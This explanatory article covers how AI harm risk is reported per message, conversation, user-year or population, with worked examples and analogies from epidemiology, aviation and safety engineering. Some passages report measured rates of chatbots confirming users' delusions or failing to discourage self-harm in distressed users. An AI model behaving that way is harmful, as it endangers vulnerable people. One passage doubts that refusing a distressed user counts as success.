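# Reporting the risk of harm from AI systems: per interaction, per user or per year

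## What does a risk figure for an AI system count?

A risk figure for an AI system measures how often people come to harm in connection with its use. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have kept such figures for decades, but the practice is new for AI. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found no agreement on how to analyse data on AI incidents or compare them over time. Developers publish some figures per message and others per user per week, and researchers also publish counts per conversation and per year. These figures can differ by many orders of magnitude for the same system.

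A hypothetical chatbot has 100 million users. Each user sends it 5,000 messages a year, about 14 a day, in 500 conversations of ten messages. For each message, the probability that the exchange harms someone is 1 in 10 million. The developer could publish any of the following figures.

| Unit | Figure | Working |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 1 in 10 million | assumed |
| One conversation | 1 in 1 million | 10 messages |
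| One user for one year | 1 in 2,000 | 5,000 messages |
| All users for one year | 50,000 harms | 500 billion messages |

All of these figures are true, and they are useful for different purposes. Suppose a rival chatbot has a harm probability of 1 in 5 million per message and the same 5,000 messages per user each year, but only 1 million users. It is twice as dangerous per message, and a person who switches to it doubles their yearly risk to 1 in 1,000. Yet it accounts for 1,000 harms a year, against the first chatbot's 50,000. Someone choosing between the two should avoid the rival, but a health ministry with one team of inspectors has good reason to send them to the first chatbot, because it causes more harm in total.

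Anyone who calculates a risk figure for an AI system has to decide which event to count and how much use to divide by. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, illustrate the difficulty with a weather forecast. A 40 percent chance of rain may mean that it rained at some point on 40 percent of similar days in the past, or that the forecaster expects rain for 40 percent of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain. They point out that the chance of any one interaction with an AI system causing harm is usually low, but the chance that at least one interaction causes harm during the year is much higher because it accumulates over people and time.

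### The event: from a user in distress to a harm that would not have happened

An interaction is one user message and the system's reply. In this invented example, a chatbot has 10 million interactions. Of these, 5,000 are sensitive, meaning that a bad reply could do serious harm, here because the user is in acute distress. In 100 of the sensitive interactions, the chatbot gives an undesired response, a reply that breaks the standard set by its developer or an outside evaluator. Two of those 100 users later injure themselves, including one who would have done so even if the chatbot had replied well.

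The figure per message is 1 in 2,000 for distress, 1 in 100,000 for undesired responses, 1 in 5 million for injuries and 1 in 10 million for injuries that would not have happened without the chatbot. A journalist who mistakes the first figure for the last overstates the harm by a factor of 5,000.

Faults in an AI system are easily confused with the damage they cause. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risk, defines a harm as physical, psychological or other consequential damage to people, organisations, society or the environment, and an error or malfunction as something that may lead to harm. Working estimates often blur this distinction. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations a year involved a chatbot encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in US users who had come to it for support. They extended published figures for ChatGPT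 to other chatbots and got about 2.4 million for 2024 and 4 million for 2025. They call this the harm estimate, but it counts undesired responses. They also searched the OECD's collection of news reports on AI incidents on the same question and, after removing duplicates and composite stories, found three individual cases for 2025, with a harm count of four. News reports cover only a fraction of incidents, so four is a minimum, and the actual number of injuries, somewhere between four and 4 million, is unknown.

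Data from real conversations show part of the same sequence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis. In 0.076 percent, the chatbot had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. In 0.048 percent, the transcript showed signs that a distortion had taken hold, such as the user acting on a false belief. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 of the first kind and 76,000 of the second each day. The rate for the third kind would give 48,000.

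These percentages share a denominator, but the cases of actual distortion are not necessarily a subset of the cases with severe potential, because the classifiers checked for actual distortion wherever the potential was moderate or severe. Dividing 0.048 by 0.076 therefore does not give the share of severe cases that end in distortion. The 0.048 percent is probably too low, since a user who acts on bad guidance may never return to the chat and mention it. It also measures only distorted beliefs identified in transcripts, which don't show what the same people would have believed without Claude.

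That last comparison is the hardest step. Epidemiologists make it by subtracting a baseline, the risk among people without the exposure. A lesson from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses lung cancer as an example. Each year, the disease killed 0.57 per 1,000 people who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, compared with 0.07 per 1,000 nonsmokers. The excess is 0.50 per 1,000, or about 88 percent of the smokers' rate. The remaining 12 percent of the smokers' lung cancer deaths would have occurred anyway. This calculation is valid only if smoking causes lung cancer, which the lesson treats as proven, and the two groups are otherwise alike.

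Chatbot users and non-users probably differ in their baseline risk of harm, because some people open a chatbot when they are already in distress. Their risk is high whatever the chatbot replies. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) on chatbots finds little scientific evidence so far of general, population-level causal links between design features and emotional harm, but growing evidence that chatbot use is correlated with such harm. That correlation could arise if chatbots caused harm or if troubled people sought them out.

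The excess can also be negative. In the invented example, the chatbot replied properly to 4,900 distressed users. If those replies prevented three injuries, the 10 million messages would result in two fewer injured people than there would be without the chatbot, even though it still harmed one person. Mengesha and colleagues ask for an estimate of net harm, which subtracts the harms avoided when the system displaces other causes of harm. A good comparison of users with non-users would capture both the injuries caused and the injuries prevented, while a tally of bad cases leaves out the prevented ones.

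### The denominator: what the count is divided by

Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur. Measured in some unit, it becomes the denominator of a rate. They advise analysts to write out the whole question before looking for data: among these subjects, with this opportunity for harm, how many of these events occur in this period? This form is pedantic, but it makes a missing part immediately obvious.

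The interaction, also called a turn, is the smallest unit in common use. It suits faults that appear in a single reply, such as a wrong drug dose. Other faults build up over a conversation, a series of interactions in one chat. In 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, described signals of risk that are subtle, spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversation. A rater who sees one message at a time may flag nothing in a chat that would alarm a clinician who read it all, so counting by message can miss problems that appear when whole conversations are assessed. For AI agents, which are programs that take many actions to carry out a task, the natural unit is the run, meaning one attempt at one task, however many actions it contains.

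In a figure per user-week, the denominator counts each person once for that week, whether they sent three messages or three thousand. A user-year is one person using a system for a year, or two people using it for six months each, so analysts can include people who used the system for only part of the year. A figure for all users over a year is the total number of harms expected, not a ratio.

Often nobody outside the company knows how much an AI system is used, so researchers use a stand-in. For self-driving cars, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) has a direct measure of use, the autonomous miles in California's motor-vehicle records. For deepfakes, it relies instead on the number of stars that people have given to open-source tools on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Incidents per star may show a trend, but they don't measure any person's risk.

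### Probability, rate, expected count, prevalence and incidence

A probability is the chance that a stated event happens given a stated opportunity. For example, a user of the invented chatbot has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being harmed within a year. This probability is also called an individual risk because it refers to one person over a stated period.

An expected count is the average number of events in a given amount of use, such as the 50,000 harms a year. It differs from the probability of at least one event, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call aggregate risk when they apply it to all the queries a model receives. If query *i* produces the bad behaviour with probability pᵢ, the aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For the invented chatbot, with 500 billion messages a year, the aggregate risk is almost exactly 1, so the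 expected count is the useful figure. For a much rarer failure, with a probability of 1 in a trillion per message, the expected count at the same volume is 0.5 a year and the chance of at least one failure is about 39 percent. When a single failure could be catastrophic, which is the case Jones and colleagues have in mind, the 39 percent is the more useful figure.

A rate divides events by exposure. In an example from the CDC, 16 new cases of heart disease in 6,400 person-years give a rate of 2.5 per 1,000 person-years. Unlike a probability, a rate can exceed 1, since one user may receive several undesired responses in a year. Ten people followed for one year also count the same as one person followed for ten years, which is valid only if the risk stays constant over time.

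Prevalence is the share of a population that has a condition during a period, and incidence covers only the new cases. In the same CDC lesson's example of 20 people over a year, ten were ill at some point, a prevalence of 50 percent. Four of the ten fell ill during that year, and 18 people were alive at its midpoint, so the incidence was 22 per 100. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This is a prevalence. A person whose crisis lasts a month can be counted in four consecutive weeks, so multiplying the weekly number by 52 does not give the number of people affected in a year.

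### Rates on hard cases and rates overall

Testers rarely measure undesired responses on a random sample of traffic, because almost all of it is harmless and failures would take a long time to appear. They pick hard cases instead. OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, chosen because they were likely to draw a bad reply. Its automated graders found that the model met the company's standard in 91 percent of them. The remaining 9 percent is a conditional rate that applies only to conversations of that kind. OpenAI warns that such error rates do not represent average traffic on the released system.

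An overall rate is the conditional rate multiplied by how often the condition occurs. In the invented chatbot, 0.05 percent of messages are sensitive and 2 percent of those receive an undesired response, so the overall rate of undesired responses from sensitive messages is 1 in 100,000. Treating a 9 percent test result as that overall rate would overstate it by a factor of 9,000. Multiplying 9 percent by 0.05 percent gives a closer figure, but it is still too high because the test conversations are harder than ordinary sensitive ones.

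A weakness of overall rates is that they change with the mix of users. Sharma and colleagues found that about 8 percent of Claude conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. The rate was under 1 percent in software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use. If an AI developer signs up a million more programmers, its overall rate will fall even if the model stays the same.

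### Who needs which figure

Between January and April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk in industry, government, civil society and research. The interviewees consistently wanted to know which harms are growing more frequent or severe, and which ones matter in a given line of work. No single unit of measurement can give all of them this information.

Model developers who want to know whether a new version is safer than the last need the conditional rate of undesired responses, per interaction or per conversation, measured on the same cases for both versions. Injuries are too rare and happen too late to guide development. A user, or a parent deciding whether a fourteen-year-old should have a companion chatbot, needs the individual risk of harm over a year for people of similar age and habits, which an average over 100 million users does not provide.

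Regulators need the total number of harms across the population to see how large the burden is, and the rate to see whether the product is at fault. Fifty thousand harms from the safest chatbot on the market require a different remedy than fifty thousand from the worst. The law does not always make clear which figure to use. The EU AI Act, for example, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but does not specify which event the probability refers to.

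Insurers also have to put a price on severity. If 1 in 1,000 of the invented chatbot's yearly harms led to a successful claim of $1 million, the expected loss would be 50 claims, or $50 million. Gasiola and colleagues call this quantity expected risk, which is the probability of each outcome times its severity, added up over all outcomes. They point out that an extremely severe but extremely unlikely outcome adds little to the sum, so a system that could cause one may still be rated low-risk.

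## How does a rate per interaction become a risk per user-year?

Suppose that each interaction with a chatbot has a probability p of producing some event, such as an undesired response. The chance that one interaction passes without the event is 1 − p. If the interactions are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't affect the next, the chance that n of them all pass without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Over a year of n interactions, the chance of at least one event is therefore:

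1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When np is small, the result is close to np. At np = 0.1, the exact chance is 9.5 percent rather than 10 percent. np is too high because it counts a user with two events twice, and the gap widens as repeat events become more common. At np = 0.5, the exact chance is 39.3 percent rather than 50 percent.

The following table gives the chance of at least one event in a year for someone who uses a chatbot about twice a week, 14 times a day or 55 times a day.

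| p per interaction | 100 interactions a year | 5,000 a year | 20,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 39.3% | 86.5% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.50% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0001% | 0.005% | 0.02% |

### At least one event, or the expected number?

The product np is also the exact expected number of events per user, whatever its size. A user with 20,000 interactions a year and a p of 1 in 10,000 has an expected two events a year and an 86.5 percent chance of at least one.

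The chance of at least one event is the right figure when only the first event matters, as with death. The expected number of events is better when each one adds harm or work, as with insurance claims or transcripts that a safety team has to review. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of queries by the failure probability, and notes that the result can differ tenfold between models with similar benchmark scores.

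Medical researchers face the same choice between counting people and counting events. *Important Considerations for Signal Detection and Evaluation* explains that tables of adverse events in drug trials generally count each patient once. A patient who has five seizures is then counted the same as a patient who has one, even though repeated events in a patient taking the drug make the drug a more likely cause. *Cumulative burden of 144 conditions, critical care hospitalisation and premature mortality*, a study of people with cancer, instead reports the mean number of events per 100 people, because the share of people with at least one event leaves out any later events.

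Gasiola and colleagues recommend giving estimates under several interpretations of probability, because no single one suits every purpose. For a chatbot, publishing both the expected number of events per user and the share of users with at least one event also lets readers see whether the same people are affected repeatedly. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the average number of events per affected user. A result close to 1 means that most affected users had only one event, while a result of 10 means that they had ten on average.

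### Linked interactions and a changing p

Real interactions aren't independent. A user who gets a bad answer may ask again, and a chatbot that has accepted a false premise may build on it. This doesn't change the expected number of events, because averages add up whether or not the events are linked. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety in conversations of several turns, uses a standard result called the union bound, under which the chance of at least one unsafe reply can't exceed the sum of the chances at each turn. With an average p of 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 interactions a year, the yearly chance is at most 10 percent, however the failures are linked. If p never falls below some minimum m while a conversation is still free of failures, the chance of at least one failure over n turns is at least 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

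Both limits depend on the value of p for each turn in real use, after everything that came before it. If testers measured p on opening messages, it may be too low for the fortieth message, and the risk could then exceed np.

Failures that come in bursts reduce the share of users affected, because more of them happen to people who have already had one. The size of this effect depends on the absolute chance of a repeat. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found that factual claims in Qwen3 models' answers were more likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim than after a supported one, by a factor of 1.1 in the smallest model and 1.7 in the largest one tested. Even the larger factor would barely change the yearly figure at a p of 1 in 10,000, since the chance of failure just after another would still be only 1.7 in 10,000. If each failure instead gave the next interaction a 50% chance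 of failing, failures would come in runs of two on average, so there would be half as many runs as failures.

Some harm builds up over many interactions, none of which is bad on its own. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes risk that develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of interactions, and examines how individually acceptable outputs can contribute to severe harm over time. For example, a user might become steadily more isolated over six months of pleasant conversation. Researchers can't calculate that risk from a rate per interaction, so they have to count such harm per user from the start.

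The formula also assumes that p stays the same all year, but developers often replace their models, and failure rates change when they do. On *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, GPT-5.4 failed on 58.0 percent of prompts, while its successor GPT-5.5 did significantly better and Claude Fable 5 failed on 2.3 percent. These rates come from test prompts, not ordinary use, but a child whose chatbot switched models in July would be unlikely to have had the same p all year.

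The probability of a harmful reply also varies between queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested several models on 313 harmful queries. Sampling 10,000 replies to each query raised the number of queries with at least one harmful reply by a factor of 6 to 60. Many queries that look safe after one attempt therefore have a small chance of producing a harmful reply.

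For a single user, variation in risk between interactions makes little difference to the yearly risk. The exact chance of at least one event is one minus the product of (1 − p) over all the user's interactions, which is the formula Jones and colleagues use for aggregate risk. Suppose a user has 1,000 interactions, of which 999 carry no risk and one has a 10 percent chance of an event. The average p is 1 in 10,000 and the yearly chance is 10 percent, compared with 9.5 percent if every interaction had the average risk. Variation between users has a much larger effect, and it lowers the average yearly risk instead of raising it.

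### Unequal risk between users

The same average rate can produce very different risks per user-year, depending on how harm is distributed among users. If the probability of harm is 1 in 10,000 per interaction for every user, and each has 1,000 interactions a year, 9.5 percent of users are harmed at least once a year. The average is also 1 in 10,000 if the probability is 1 in 100 for 1 percent of users and zero for everyone else. Each user at risk then expects ten events a year and is almost certain to have at least one, so about 1 percent of all users are harmed. Among a million users, there are 100,000 events a year in both cases, but they affect about 95,000 people in the first and 10,000 in the second.

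This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. Plotted against p, the function 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is concave, which means that it rises steeply at first and then flattens as it approaches 1. For any concave function, the average of the values is never higher than the value at the average:

E[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[p])ⁿ

Here E stands for the average over users. If each user's interactions are independent, putting an average p into the basic formula therefore gives the largest share of affected users compatible with that average. The function is also concave in n, so the share also falls if a few heavy users account for most of the interactions.

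Unequal use can also distort the average. Suppose one user has 100 interactions a year at no risk, and another has 1,900 at a risk of 1 in 1,000 per interaction. The average of their two probabilities is 1 in 2,000. Multiplying this by the average of 1,000 interactions gives 0.5 events per user, but the correct number is 0.95, because the user at higher risk also has more interactions. Dividing all events by all interactions avoids the error because it weights each user's risk by their number of interactions.

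Real users don't divide neatly into a risky 1 percent and a safe 99 percent. Statisticians often describe a smooth spread of risks with a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean μ is α/(α + β), and θ = 1/(α + β) measures how much the risks differ. The chance that a randomly chosen user has at least one event in n interactions is:

1 − ∏ (1 − μ + jθ)/(1 + jθ), with j running from 0 to n − 1

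van Eekelen, Putter and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of the beta‐geometric model with landmarking for dynamic prediction*, use this formula for couples who are trying to conceive, with each menstrual cycle as one opportunity. When θ is zero, everyone is alike and it reduces to the basic formula. The next table applies it to the example of 1,000 interactions and an average p of 1 in 10,000.

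| How p varies between users | Users with at least one event | Events per affected user |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 9.5% | 1.05 |
| Beta, α = 1 | 9.1% | 1.1 |
| Beta, α = 0.1 | 6.7% | 1.5 |
| Beta, α = 0.01 | 2.4% | 4.2 |
| 1% of users at 1 in 100, the rest at zero | 1.0% | 10 |

The distributions in the bottom two rows have the same mean and standard deviation, yet one produces more than twice as many affected users as the other. An analyst therefore needs to know the shape of the distribution, especially how many users have practically no risk. *Fecundability and Sterility by Age*, a study of Japanese couples, compares three models of the chance of conceiving: one with the same chance for everyone in an age group, one with a beta distribution, and one with a beta distribution plus a share of couples who cannot conceive. The third is probably the most natural for chatbots, since someone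 who only asks for help with spreadsheets has almost no chance of getting a bad reply about suicide.

Fertility research also shows how much it can matter whether everyone is assumed to have the same chance. In an example from *Time to Pregnancy*, couples have an average chance of 36.4 percent of conceiving in their first cycle. If every couple had that chance in every cycle, 99.6 percent would conceive within 12 cycles. If chances vary between couples and 5 percent are sterile, the figure is 90.6 percent.

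When users' risks differ, the average risk among those who haven't yet had an event also falls over time, because the users at highest risk tend to have events early. In the beta example with α = 0.01, users with no event in their first 1,000 interactions have an average p of about 9 in a million, eleven times lower than the average at the start, though nobody's own risk has changed. A developer who studies only long-standing, unharmed users will therefore underestimate the risk to new ones.

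Assuming a constant risk per exposure gives badly wrong predictions for HIV. *The Rise and Fall of HIV in High-Prevalence Countries* (Nagelkerke, Arora and colleagues, 2014) cites a study of 563 heterosexual partners of infected people. The risk of infection was 10 percent for those with fewer than ten unprotected contacts, and rose to only 23 percent after 2,000. A constant risk high enough to infect 10 percent of people in ten contacts would infect practically everyone within 2,000. Some people may be far more susceptible than others. The paper also discusses acquired immunity and a highly infectious early phase in the infected partner, either of which would make each person's own risk per contact fall over time. A similar curve for a chatbot would be just as ambiguous, because vulnerable users might have been harmed early, or everyone might have learned which questions to avoid.

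Milder differences between people have less effect on the total. *Dynamics of trachoma infection in West Africa* estimates the weekly risk of an eye infection for 1,410 people in two villages. The average is 0.98 percent, individual risks vary ninefold, and a beta distribution with α = 6 and β = 600 fits the spread. Over 25 weeks the average risk is 22 percent, almost exactly what the basic formula gives if everyone has the same weekly risk. The average is still a poor guide to any one villager's risk, which ranged from 8.5 to 42 percent over the period.

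### Why a weekly share cannot be multiplied by 52

OpenAI reports that 0.15 percent of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Multiplying by 52 gives 7.8 percent a year, but that is correct only if no user shows the signs in more than one week. In a fixed base of 100 million users, 150,000 show the signs each week, which adds up to 7.8 million people a year only if they are different people every week.

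| Who shows the signs each week | Different people in a year | Yearly share |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same people | 150,000 | 0.15% |
| Each week independent of the others | 7.5 million | 7.5% |
| Never the same person twice | 7.8 million | 7.8% |

The weekly figure is the same in all three cases, but the yearly share differs by a factor of up to 52. If weeks are independent, the yearly share is close to its maximum, because a person who shows the signs in one week has the same 0.15 percent chance as anyone else of showing them in the next.

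Health economists have a standard method for converting a probability from one period to another. *Cost-Utility Analysis of Venous Thromboembolism Prophylaxis Strategies*, for example, turns a two-year probability P into a rate, r = −ln(1 − P)/t, and then into a one-year probability, 1 − e^(−r). Applied to the weekly 0.15 percent, the method gives 7.5 percent a year. That result assumes a constant risk of a new event, but the weekly share also includes continuing cases.

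The missing quantity is the average number of weeks in which an affected user shows the signs during the year:

yearly share = 52 × weekly share ÷ average number of weeks per affected user

The yearly share is just under 2 percent if the average is four weeks and about 0.8 percent if it is ten weeks.

Clinical research casts doubt on both the assumption of independence and the assumption of permanence. *Thinking About Suicide for a Long Time*, a review of studies on persistent suicidal thoughts, reports that such thoughts often fluctuate over hours and days but also persist for months or years in many people. *The prevalence of suicidal ideation identified by the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale* followed women with postnatal depression. Of the 32 who had suicidal thoughts at the start, 56 percent reported them again four weeks later, compared with 9 percent of those who had not. After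 18 weeks the figures were 15 and 6 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The group was small and its members were patients with depression, so these percentages can't be applied to chatbot users.

Repeating the weekly measurement won't show whether the same users are affected each time. *Longitudinal experiences and risk factors for common mental health problems*, a study of female sex workers in Nairobi, found recent suicidal behaviour in 10.2, 10.2 and 10.4 percent of participants in three successive surveys. These could have been the same women each time or different ones. For mental health problems in general, the researchers could distinguish persistent cases from new ones because they had linked the records of 877 women across the surveys. Of the women with a problem at the first survey, 27.3 percent had a persistent one at the last, while 4.5 percent of the other women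 had developed a new one.

A chatbot developer would need the same kind of linked records, listing the weeks in which each account was active and the weeks in which it showed the signs. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) calls for researchers to gather such longitudinal data on AI use. The developer would have to release only the number of different accounts that showed the signs during the year, not any conversations. Even the share of one week's cases that reappeared four weeks later would narrow the range.

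The records would also show how many people used the system over the year. If 100 million people use the chatbot each week but 150 million use it at some point in the year, the maximum yearly share falls from 7.8 to 5.2 percent. The automated classifier's errors also need checking, because the share of users wrongly flagged grows when a weekly rate is converted to a yearly one. If a third of the weekly 0.15 percent were false alarms that affected different users at random, those false alarms alone would flag about 2.6 percent of users over the year.

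### From sensitive interactions to harm

Because developers can rarely observe injuries directly, analysts can build an estimate of harm from three factors:

expected harms per user-year = sensitive interactions per user-year × undesired-response rate in those interactions × chance that harm follows an undesired response

A user of the invented chatbot has 5,000 interactions a year, of which 0.05 percent, or 2.5, are sensitive. The chatbot gives an undesired response in 2 percent of those, which is 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. Each undesired response has a 1 percent chance of causing harm that would not have happened anyway, so the risk is 0.0005 harms per user-year, or 1 in 2,000.

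Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, combine the rate of sensitive queries with the rate of bad replies. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 percent of a benchmark's queries about self-harm. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, about 5 in 10,000 queries were about self-harm. Multiplying that share by the 2.2 percent the model did not refuse gives about 1 unrefused self-harm query per 100,000 queries, or roughly 0.05 a year for someone who sends 5,000 queries a year. The estimate assumes that real queries are as difficult as the benchmark's. It also treats every refusal as a success, which is doubtful when the user is in distress and needs help.

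Yu and colleagues also combined test results, survey data and an assumed frequency of use to estimate how often chatbots respond inadequately to US teenagers with mental health problems. By their estimate, ChatGPT replies with too little empathy or understanding in 4.2 percent of teenagers' conversations about non-suicidal self-injury, or about 100,000 interactions a month. In scenarios about suicide attempts, the OpenAI and Anthropic models they tested each responded inadequately in 12.5 percent of cases. The estimated burden of potential harm was still about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, largely because the researchers put the share of use at 59 percent for OpenAI's platform and 3 percent for Anthropic's. They state that their measure does not estimate the probability of harm or the number of people harmed.

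Analysts cannot determine the remaining factor, the chance that harm follows, from transcripts alone. If they know only that this chance lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, their final estimate has a hundredfold range, however precisely they measure the other two factors.

The product is also an average over all users. If every sensitive interaction with the invented chatbot came from the same 1 percent of users, each of those users would have 250 a year and receive about five undesired responses. Their yearly risk of an injury caused by the chatbot would be about 1 in 20, and everyone else's would be zero.

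## How does exposure to AI differ from exposure to other hazards?

When engineers, doctors and regulators chose units of risk, they generally looked for a measure of use that rises and falls with the danger and that somebody already counts. Messages are the obvious candidate for AI because companies count them automatically, but the danger is concentrated in a small share of them.

### How other fields choose a unit

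Road safety agencies report deaths both per mile driven and per resident. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that about 39,300 people died on American roads in 2024, which is 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or 11.6 per 100,000 residents. Analysts can use the rate per mile to compare years or states in which people drove different distances. The rate per resident measures the burden on public health, and it rises when people drive more, even if each mile is as safe as before.

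Airlines count accidents per flight. The International Air Transport Association recorded 1.13 per million flights in 2024. Most accidents happen around take-off and landing, so a ten-hour flight is far less than ten times as dangerous as a one-hour flight, and a rate per hour would make long-haul airlines look safer than they are. US officials count accidents per hour for general aviation, which is largely private and recreational flying, because the government surveys aircraft owners about the hours they fly. General aviation has roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours.

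Drug trials often report events per 100 patient-years. In ARISTOTLE, a 2011 trial of blood thinners, the rate of major bleeding was 2.13 per 100 patient-years on apixaban and 3.09 on warfarin. Like user-years, patient-years include patients who join late or stop early only for the time they were treated.

Contraception researchers report the share of women who become pregnant in the first year of use, rather than a failure rate per act of intercourse, because few couples keep count. For the pill, that share is about 7 percent with typical use and 0.3 percent with perfect use. Reporting both figures separates the pill's own failures from those caused by how people take it.

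Social platforms publish the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Meta estimated that in early 2025, 7 or 8 of every 10,000 views on Facebook were of bullying or harassment. The company counts views because a post that a million people see does more damage than one that nobody sees. Of these hazard measures, this one is the most similar to a chatbot's rate per message, although a chatbot's reply usually has only one reader.

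### Micromorts and hours of exposure

Analysts need a common unit to compare hazards as different as surgery and motorcycling. Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford, proposed the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. The US road death rate of 11.6 per 100,000 people a year equals 116 micromorts per person, or about one every three days.

Micromorts make it easy to add up small risks. If every harm from the hypothetical chatbot in the earlier sections were a death, each message would carry a tenth of a micromort, and a year's 5,000 messages would carry 500, more than four times the average American's yearly risk of dying on the roads.

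In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr calculated deaths per person-hour of exposure for activities such as flying, hunting and skiing. He thought risk per hour was closer than risk per year to how people decide whether to take up an activity. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times as high when they choose them as when others impose them.

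Both units are awkward for AI. A micromort figure would leave out most of the harms that people attribute to chatbots, because they aren't fatal. Starr's hour would count an hour spent on a spreadsheet formula the same as an hour spent discussing suicide. It works for skiing because hours of skiing are much alike.

### Failure per demand and failure per hour

Designers of safety systems measure dangerous failure either per hour or per demand, a demand being an occasion on which the system has to respond. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* explains that IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that keep machinery safe, separates low-demand from high-demand systems at one demand a year. According to Intertek (2026), a testing company, engineers rate a low-demand system by its average probability of dangerous failure on demand,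 and a high-demand or continuous system by its average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives emergency protection at a chemical plant as an example of a system that responds on demand, and the fly-by-wire controls of an aircraft as one that works continuously.

A fault in a rarely used system can stay hidden and does no harm until the system is needed, so Lundteigen and Rausand say that engineers want to know the probability that the system is already broken at that moment. In a system that works constantly, a fault can cause an accident immediately, so engineers want to know how often faults occur.

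Suppose a shut-off valve breaks once in 100 years on average, and an inspector checks it once a year. A fault then stays hidden for about six months, so the valve is broken 0.5 percent of the time. If the plant needs the valve once in ten years, it will have an accident about once in 2,000 years. If the plant needs it every hour, multiplying 0.5 percent by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 44 accidents a year, far too many for a valve that breaks once a century. The multiplication counts the same broken valve again every hour, although someone would repair it after the first accident. Analog Devices, a chip maker, therefore rejects failure per demand as a measure for high-demand systems.

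Failure per demand works for a popular chatbot, even though heavy use seems to put it in the high-demand category. The average user of the invented chatbot has 2.5 sensitive interactions a year, not far above the standard's boundary, but its 100 million users together have about eight every second. Multiplying the failure rate by the number of sensitive interactions doesn't count one fault many times over, because a chatbot that answers one distressed user badly may answer the next one well. The exception is a fault that persists, such as a bad update, which puts every conversation at risk until the developer withdraws it. The harm from such a fault depends on how many hours it stays in place, as with a continuous system.

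### Billions of messages, very unevenly spread

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, counted 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025. That is about 26 messages per user per week, or fewer than four a day. OpenAI economists did much of the research, using the company's records. The researchers ran automated classifiers on one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations to find out what people talk about.

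Practical guidance, information and writing accounted for nearly 80 percent of conversations. Only 1.9 percent of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, but at 2.6 billion messages a day, that is about 50 million daily. The true share may be higher, because the classified sample excludes deleted conversations and users who gave their age as under 18. Teenagers' chats and deleted chats are plausibly more personal than average.

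Exposure to AI also changes quickly. The same study put the number of messages on consumer plans at 451 million a day in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a year later. Part of the growth came from existing users. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that groups who joined at the same time became more active over the following months. A user's yearly risk can therefore rise while the risk per message stays constant. The same can happen with driving, but road safety agencies have never had to deal with a sixfold increase in traffic in one year.

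Average exposure to AI is a poor guide to an individual user's exposure. *Experiences from Integrating Large Language Model Chatbots into the Classroom* (2024) recorded how 214 students used a chatbot provided for their courses. Eighteen of them, about 8 percent, sent more than half of the messages, while 60 percent sent fewer than ten each. The two most active students each sent more than 400. These were computing students using a coursework tool, so the exact proportions won't apply to ChatGPT, but a risk figure for the average student would have described almost nobody in the group.

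Emotional use is also concentrated. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In the first, the researchers ran classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to find cues such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. They focused on heavy users of the voice mode, whom they identified by selecting the 1,000 most active users each day and following them from then on.

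Among about 6,000 of these heavy users who spoke mostly English, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, often in fewer than 1 percent of their conversations. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Even heavy use is therefore a poor proxy for emotional use. For example, someone who practises Spanish aloud with the chatbot for two hours a day is hardly exposed to this kind of risk.

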